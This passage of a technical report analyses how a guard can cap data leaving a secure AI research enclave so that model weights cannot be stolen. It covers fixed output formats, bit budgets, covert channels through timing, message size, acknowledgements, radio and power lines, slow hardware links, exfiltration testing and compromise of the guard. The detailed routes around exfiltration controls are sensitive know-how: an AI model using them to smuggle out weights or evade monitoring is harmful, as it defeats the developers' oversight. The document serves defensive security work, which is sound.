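File names are metadata, as are author names, software versions and creation times. A separate NIST control requires filters on metadata. The simplest filter for the example day is to discard all of it and have the guard name the files.

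Optional fields and missing files also count, because leaving something out can convey information. A run that may report yes, no or nothing has three choices and can convey 1.58 bits instead of one. This matters less for longer records. A whole run in the example can carry 21,400 bits, and allowing it to be missing adds one possibility to 2²¹⁴⁰⁰, which makes practically no difference. A message's length and the time it is sent can also convey information, unless the guard fixes both.

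If the developer overlooked every choice in the table, the limit would rise to about 46 million bits a day, a little more than double. Copying the 250 GB would still take about 118 years, so a defender can tolerate a few counting errors of this size. Allowing a field with no maximum length is a much worse mistake, because it removes the limit. JSON, for instance, allows any number of spaces between values, so if a guard forwarded a file with its original spacing, the format would set no limit on the leak.

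### What researchers lose

The restricted day's traffic contains no logs, transcripts or images, which made up more than 95 per cent of the original traffic. No published study appears to have measured how much such a format would slow research, but the effect probably depends on the kind of work.

Debugging would be harder because event codes cover only failures that somebody anticipated. A new kind of failure would appear as "unknown error", when a log might have shown its cause. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by first testing their code with a lower-risk model in the wider SL5 Network, where Thiergart and colleagues allow such models to run. Many programming errors would show up there, and the team could read the full logs. Errors that appear only with the protected weights or at full scale would still need investigation inside the enclave.

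Qualitative evaluation means reading a model's answers to see how it behaves. A score cannot replace this, because it may show that a new model refuses more requests but not that it refuses them rudely. The limit still allows some reading because it restricts the number of bits, not the kind of content. If each token takes 16 bits, a 500-token answer takes 1 kB, and releasing 100 such answers a day would raise the total by about 4 per cent. Fifty error messages of 1,000 characters each would add about 1.5 per cent.

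A small, fixed allowance of text might therefore remove much of the burden with little downside. The guard should count each item at its full capacity, 16 bits per token or 6.57 bits per character, so that the limit still holds if the attacker has replaced the text with payload. Researchers would have to decide which answers are worth reading, but they could ask for more answers on days when they need fewer curves.

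Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal calculations, does not fit into any such allowance. If a model calculates 10,000 internal numbers for each token, at 16 bits each, the numbers for 134 tokens, roughly a paragraph of text, would use up the whole day's limit. Researchers would have to do this work inside the boundary and release only summaries.

The SL5 Standard takes this approach, but its ban on interactive coding in the enclaves slows interpretability research. Researchers in this field often try an idea, look at the result and change the code a minute later. If each change has to be tested and signed first, they will try fewer ideas. Thiergart and colleagues also list as an open question whether the hardware controls they want on running programs are feasible for this kind of work.

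Developers can move people as well as software inside the boundary. A researcher who reads transcripts on a screen in the enclave does not need to export them. Putting the screen outside and sending it only the picture would not help, because one uncompressed colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels holds 3 MB, more than the example cluster releases in a day.

Access to such rooms is expensive and inconvenient. Under the SL5 Standard, only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the protected areas unescorted, at least two authorised people must be present at all times, and nobody may bring in a phone or other wireless device. The standard applies these rules to the whole SL5 Network, so researchers at a company that follows it would already bear most of this burden. A company with a weaker outer boundary would have to change much more.

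The fixed format seems workable for routine training runs, where researchers mostly need to know whether the curve looks right and how the scores compare. It could severely hamper exploratory work unless the developer also provides good tools and working space inside the secure area. Moving researchers inside also creates a risk, because although they cannot memorise 62.5 GB of numbers, they can easily remember how a new training method works.

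### Secrets small enough to fit

A limit of 2.7 MB a day protects the weights because they are large, but it does almost nothing to protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key fits into 26 of the ten-bit values, so a single loss curve of 200 points could carry seven keys.

Some keys, such as those for the encrypted disks that carry large transfers between enclaves, protect the weights themselves. If an attacker leaked a disk's key and an accomplice stole or copied the disk, the accomplice could read everything on it, even though only 256 bits had passed the guard. This attack is an inference from the design in the SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues. The standard provides some protection against it by requiring the AI processors in an enclave to keep their keys in dedicated hardware that the host computer cannot read. A developer can also use a new key for every disk and track where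 each disk is.

A less obvious gap is that small models take less time to leak. A model with 2 billion parameters takes up 1 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and the example cluster could leak it in about a year. If an enclave holds models of different sizes worth protecting, the developer should calculate the limit from the smallest.

Research ideas can be smaller still. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe these insights as often compact and easy to transfer, and warn that they can leak through narrow channels, such as a conversation or a visible screen. A new training method might fit into a few pages, and the example day has room for several books of plain text.

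Such insights can be very valuable. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who obtained several years of unpublished improvements could save a large part of the cost of training a comparable model.

Tightening the format until no insight could fit would leave researchers with almost no results. Even honest results may reveal something, since outsiders can infer from a loss curve that falls unusually fast that the developer has found a better method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead recommend compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people and machines have all the information and an attacker who compromises one project could send out only that project's secrets. They expect the strictest versions to interfere with daily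 work more than weight security does, because the rules have to cover conversations and travel as well as files.

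## What must the guard enforce for the limit to hold?

The example cluster's limit of 2.7 MB a day comes from counting what its files can contain. The count is wrong if an attacker can send data by another route, or if an outsider can learn something from the way the guard delivers the files. The limit is real only under these conditions:

- The defender has counted every path by which data can leave, including those that nobody intended as paths.
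- All outgoing data goes through the guard, and nobody inside the cluster can reprogram it.
- The timing and size of messages give an outsider no extra information, and neither do the replies that confirm the arrival of incoming data.

### Counting every path out

Ordinary maintenance can also carry data out. A failed 1 TB disk returned to its supplier can hold as much data as the fixed format releases in about 1,000 years. Monitoring software may also send temperature and fault reports to a separate network. The developer therefore has to destroy old disks on site, give those reports a fixed format, and count them toward the limit.

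Comer and Young (2026), in *Applying STPA*, use an engineering method to plan the defence of an AI data centre against a state. The method starts from the losses to prevent and works back to the failures that could cause them, so it may reveal paths that a list of network cables would omit. They report that only subject-matter experts could refine the plan accurately.

Data can also leave by physical paths. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a non-profit institute that studies risks from AI, surveys radio, sound, power lines and cooling water. It cites an experiment in which ordinary memory chips transmitted 100,000 bits per second by radio through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. In another, software alone transmitted 1,000 bits per second over a power line by varying the processor's power consumption.

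The capacity C of such a path depends on the width B of its frequency band and the ratio of signal power S to noise power N:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

A defender can reduce S with shielding and filters, or increase N with a jammer. Limiting a 1 GHz band to 1,000 bits per second requires noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. That seems achievable for radio. According to MIRI, some enclosures designed to an NSA specification already weaken signals between 100 MHz and 10 GHz by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks in the enclaves that meet the same specification.

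MIRI recommends tolerating a leak of a few thousand bits per second, because suppressing all leakage would cost far more. It estimates that the parts for its example design would cost less than 1 per cent of the price of the cluster, but this figure comes from a three-week desk study, and nobody has built the design. The design is also meant for inspectors who check that a data centre's owner is complying with an international agreement. A developer that has reduced its permitted traffic to 250 bits per second needs a stricter standard, since a leak of 5,000 bits per second would carry 20 times as much data as the permitted traffic.

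### Timing

Suppose the guard forwards one message a second and the sender can choose the exact moment. A partner who measures arrival times to the millisecond can distinguish 1,000 slots, so each choice conveys log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Over a day this adds up to 108 kB. Inspecting or recomputing the messages would not reveal the hidden data, because their contents could be legitimate.

Random delays help only partly. If the guard delays each message by a random amount of up to 100 milliseconds, the partner can still distinguish about ten sending times, which is enough for 3.3 bits per message.

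Releasing messages on a fixed schedule removes the timing channel. The guard holds each message until the start of the next second. If no message is waiting, the guard sends a dummy. Without dummies, the attacker could use silence as a signal and convey up to one bit a second, or about 11 kB a day.

Constant traffic wastes a lot of bandwidth on a fast link, because the link has to run at full speed even when there is little to send, but at 250 bits per second the waste is negligible. A research cluster can also tolerate longer delays than most systems, so its guard could release each day's results in one batch at a fixed hour.

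### Message size and acknowledgements

When the partner can read a message, its length is part of the content, so a defender who counts every permitted message has already included it. Length matters more when the partner can only watch an encrypted link, for instance from inside a telephone company. If messages can have any of 1,024 lengths, the partner can learn up to 10 bits from the length of each one.

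The guard can prevent this by padding every message to the same size before encrypting it. Padding wastes capacity when most messages are short, but run records in the fixed format are all the same length anyway.

Incoming data can also give an attacker a way to send data out. When a machine in the wider network sends training data to the enclave, the enclave usually returns an acknowledgement, a short reply confirming that a packet arrived, for each packet. An attacker in the enclave can encode one bit in each acknowledgement by sending it slightly early or slightly late. If 1 TB enters in a day in packets of 1,000 bytes, this amounts to 125 MB, about 46 times the limit on files.

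Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory developed the Network Pump for this problem. The pump sits between the two machines, stores incoming messages, and adds random variation to the timing of the acknowledgements. In *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2012), Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, including Kang and Moskowitz, modelled how well the pump works.

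A slow signal can still get through a device of this kind because its storage is finite. If the receiver stops taking messages, the storage fills up and the device has to make the sender wait. A link that carries data only inwards avoids this problem, but the sender then gets no acknowledgements, so it has to send enough redundant data for the enclave to repair any losses.

The table compares these paths with the permitted files. The rates are rough and come from different settings.

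| Path | Bits per second | Time to copy 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of one message a second | 10 | 1,600 years |
| All files in the fixed format | 250 | 64 years |
| Power consumption varied by software | 1,000 | 16 years |
| Physical leak of the size MIRI would tolerate | 5,000 | 3.2 years |
| One bit per acknowledgement, 1 TB a day arriving | 11,600 | 1.4 years |
| Radio through a concrete wall | 100,000 | 58 days |

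### What older guidance tolerated

US government criteria from the 1980s classed a covert channel as high-bandwidth above 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. The fixed format, at 250 bits per second, would have counted as high-bandwidth, but the criteria had to cover secrets much smaller than model weights. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in about four minutes, while a 62.5 GB copy of the weights takes almost 16,000 years.

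The covert-channel guide in *The Rainbow Books*, a US government series on computer security, tells developers to estimate a channel's rate by assuming that there is no noise, that no other programs interfere, and that the two parties lose no time coordinating. In one example, on an early personal computer, a program could signal to another at about 48 bits per second by filling a shared table of file records or leaving space in it.

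The guide also advises developers to consider the combined rate of several channels, although the official criteria did not require it. The combined rate matters for weights because an attacker can split them across every available channel.

The guide describes a system that slowed these channels by making the clocks available to programs less precise, which reduced performance by 5 to 6 per cent. A later review by DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, endorses Moskowitz and Kang's argument that nobody can eliminate covert channels completely without significant operational drawbacks.

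### Regular traffic in practice

In *IOValve*, Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) built and measured a device that combines fixed timing with fixed sizes. They designed it for cloud customers who do not trust the software that processes their data. The device is a network card with its own processor and memory, and it is the rented computer's only network connection.

The card copies outgoing data from the computer into its own memory at regular intervals. It then sends encrypted messages of one size at a fixed rate to a preset list of recipients, adding dummy messages where necessary. Acknowledgements also follow a regular pattern. Someone watching the cable sees only a steady stream of random-looking data.

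Lee and colleagues tested whether software could affect the timing by overloading the computer's memory. With an ordinary connection, the average delay rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds, which an observer could easily detect. With IOValve, it rose only from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds. They also compared the full distributions of delays, using a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It was 1 for the ordinary connection and 0.069 for IOValve.

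The small remaining difference may be real. If the 1,000 measurements in each condition were independent, chance would produce a value above about 0.061 only one time in 20. However, Lee and colleagues switched off the fixed schedule for this test to make any effect easier to see, and the schedule should hide most of the difference when it is on.

Real workloads slowed only slightly. Fine-tuning two language models took 2.1 to 4.1 per cent longer, and a model's top speed at answering batches of prompts fell by 1.4 per cent. The network itself slowed much more, with throughput 17 to 39 per cent lower in the basic test, but these programs spend most of their time computing. The experiments used only two computers joined by a single cable. Lee and colleagues consider the design less suitable for chatbots, whose messages vary unpredictably in length.

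IOValve protects against someone watching the network, but not against the intended recipient, who can decrypt everything. On a research cluster, it could make the timing and size of traffic uninformative, but the guard would still have to restrict the contents.

The Secure Gateway Device, described by Cankaya and colleagues in work published by an AI governance group at Oxford, adds a record for later audit. The device calculates hashes (short fingerprints) of all data that enters or leaves the data centre, and an inspector keeps them. The inspector can later demand the original data and check that it matches. An audit cannot recall weights that have already left, but a developer could use a similar record to find out what an attacker sent.

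The gateway also stores incoming packets and sends them out again as a new signal on a fixed schedule, so the original light from the optical fibre never reaches the other side. That light could carry hidden data in properties that ordinary receivers ignore, such as its polarisation.

Cankaya and colleagues show that a schedule alone is not enough. At 100 billion bits per second, a window of 10 milliseconds can hold up to 625,000 small packets. An attacker who chooses how many to send can convey about 19 bits per window, or about 20 MB a day. The order of packets from different connections could convey far more. They propose fixing the number of packets per connection and sorting the connections into a standard order. An attacker could still signal by opening and closing connections, or by faking hardware failures, which they estimate would convey about 1,000 bits a day for a cluster of 200,000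 processors.

These figures are calculations for a device that exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, far below the intended speed. However, other researchers have built traffic-cleaning hardware that runs at 100 billion bits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

### Making the guard impossible to avoid

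Even a perfect schedule fails if the attacker can switch it off. IOValve's card accepts no administrative commands from the computer it controls, and takes its rules only from the data's owner when it is set up. The card can also restart the computer and reinstall the computer's software. An outbound guard should likewise be able to control the cluster without accepting administrative commands from it. A developer could also require two people to be physically present for any change to the guard's rules.

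Government guards must meet related requirements under Raise the Bar, a strategy described in NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The strategy covers all cross-domain systems that protect US classified information or are sold for export. Green Hills Software, a supplier, dates the first version to 2018 and says a presidential memorandum of January 2022 required agencies to report their progress towards compliance. CSIAC lists a July 2022 edition of the design requirements.

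Suppliers summarise the main principles as RAIN (redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable). Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* also lists secure failure, which for an outbound guard should mean a fault stops the traffic. Forcepoint's *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?* describes support for two independent filters per data type.

A second filter in series helps only if it fails in different cases from the first. If both use the same faulty software library, the second adds no protection against that fault. Thiergart and colleagues apply this principle to links between sites by requiring data to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

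Working guards do meet these requirements. Bachicha (2022), in *Birds of a Feather*, describes the NSA's list of compliant products, and AFRL's *X-ARBITOR* reports that the X-ARBITOR guard joined that list after months of laboratory assessment. This is good evidence that independent assessors can test a guard thoroughly, but it provides little evidence about data hidden in permitted values, which even a correct filter lets through.

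### A slow link as a separate limit

The SL5 Standard's bandwidth cap relies on hardware. A software speed setting offers less protection because anyone who takes over the device can change it. A developer could build a link whose electronics cannot run faster than a fixed rate. At 300 bits per second, it would carry at most 3.2 MB a day, just enough for the example format's 2.7 MB.

A per-second limit is also safer than a monthly allowance that permits the same total. An attacker with a fast link could use up a 50 GB monthly allowance in an hour, leaving the defender little time to respond.

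The slow link should be separate from the device that checks formats. Researchers will want to update the formats as their work changes, and each update could introduce a mistake. The link doesn't need to interpret the data, so the developer can leave the link unchanged for years.

### Testing the limit

SC-7(10) requires exfiltration tests and lets each organisation decide how often to run them. Such tests are much easier to judge for a fixed limit than for a scanner. The developer can give a test team full control of the machines inside the boundary and random data in place of weights, then measure how much of that data the team's partner outside recovers in a day. If that exceeds 2.7 MB, the developer has overlooked a path or a choice.

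The team should also try to make the guard misbehave, for example by filling its storage, cutting its power or sending malformed files. It can test the timing by recording when messages leave while the cluster is idle and while it is overloaded, as Lee and colleagues did. Even if this team cannot exceed the limit, someone else might, so the developer still needs the calculation.

### When a state attacks the guard

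The analysis so far assumes that the guard works as designed. A state with a budget of $1 billion may find it easier to compromise the guard, by bribing a maintainer or altering a chip before delivery, than to hide data from it.

The usual reply is that a small device with one fixed job is much easier to verify than a research cluster. The main parts of IOValve, for instance, have about 2,600 lines of code. But that count excludes the libraries they use and the full Linux operating system the card runs, so far more code has to work correctly.

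Formal verification offers stronger assurance by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. In *vCDS*, Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues criticise existing guards for relying on core software without such proofs and for being closed to independent checks. They propose a guard based on seL4, a small operating-system core with formally verified properties. Their claim that proven trustworthiness cannot be broken is too strong, because a proof covers only the specified properties and usually assumes that the hardware works correctly.

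RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes applying formal verification to a whole facility, a Security Level 5 data centre for running finished models. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts, with one-way links and formally verified rules for communication between them. RAND believes that developers could build one today with proven technology, but it also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so the complete facility is still a plan. Its software would be fixed and its connections limited, which suits a finished model better than a research cluster, though a developer could apply these restrictions to the guard alone.

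Verifying the chips is harder. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. An attacker could alter the design, change the chip during manufacture or replace it inside its package, and the owner could not fix these changes with a software update. Cankaya and colleagues' own design avoids relying on any one processor. It uses optical splitters to send a copy of the signal to each party, so both can check what the device does. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes a similar approach and relies on repeated computation and cross-checks.

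A developer can use the same idea to monitor its own guard. A separate counter from another supplier, placed on the outer side of the link, can measure how many bits leave without interpreting them. If the guard starts sending too much, the counter can cut the connection.

The separate slow link also limits the damage if an attacker takes complete control of the device that checks formats. The link still carries only 3.2 MB a day, so even with every message filled with payload, a 62.5 GB copy would take about 53 years, compared with 64 when the guard works perfectly. To steal the weights much faster, the attacker would also have to compromise the link and the counter.
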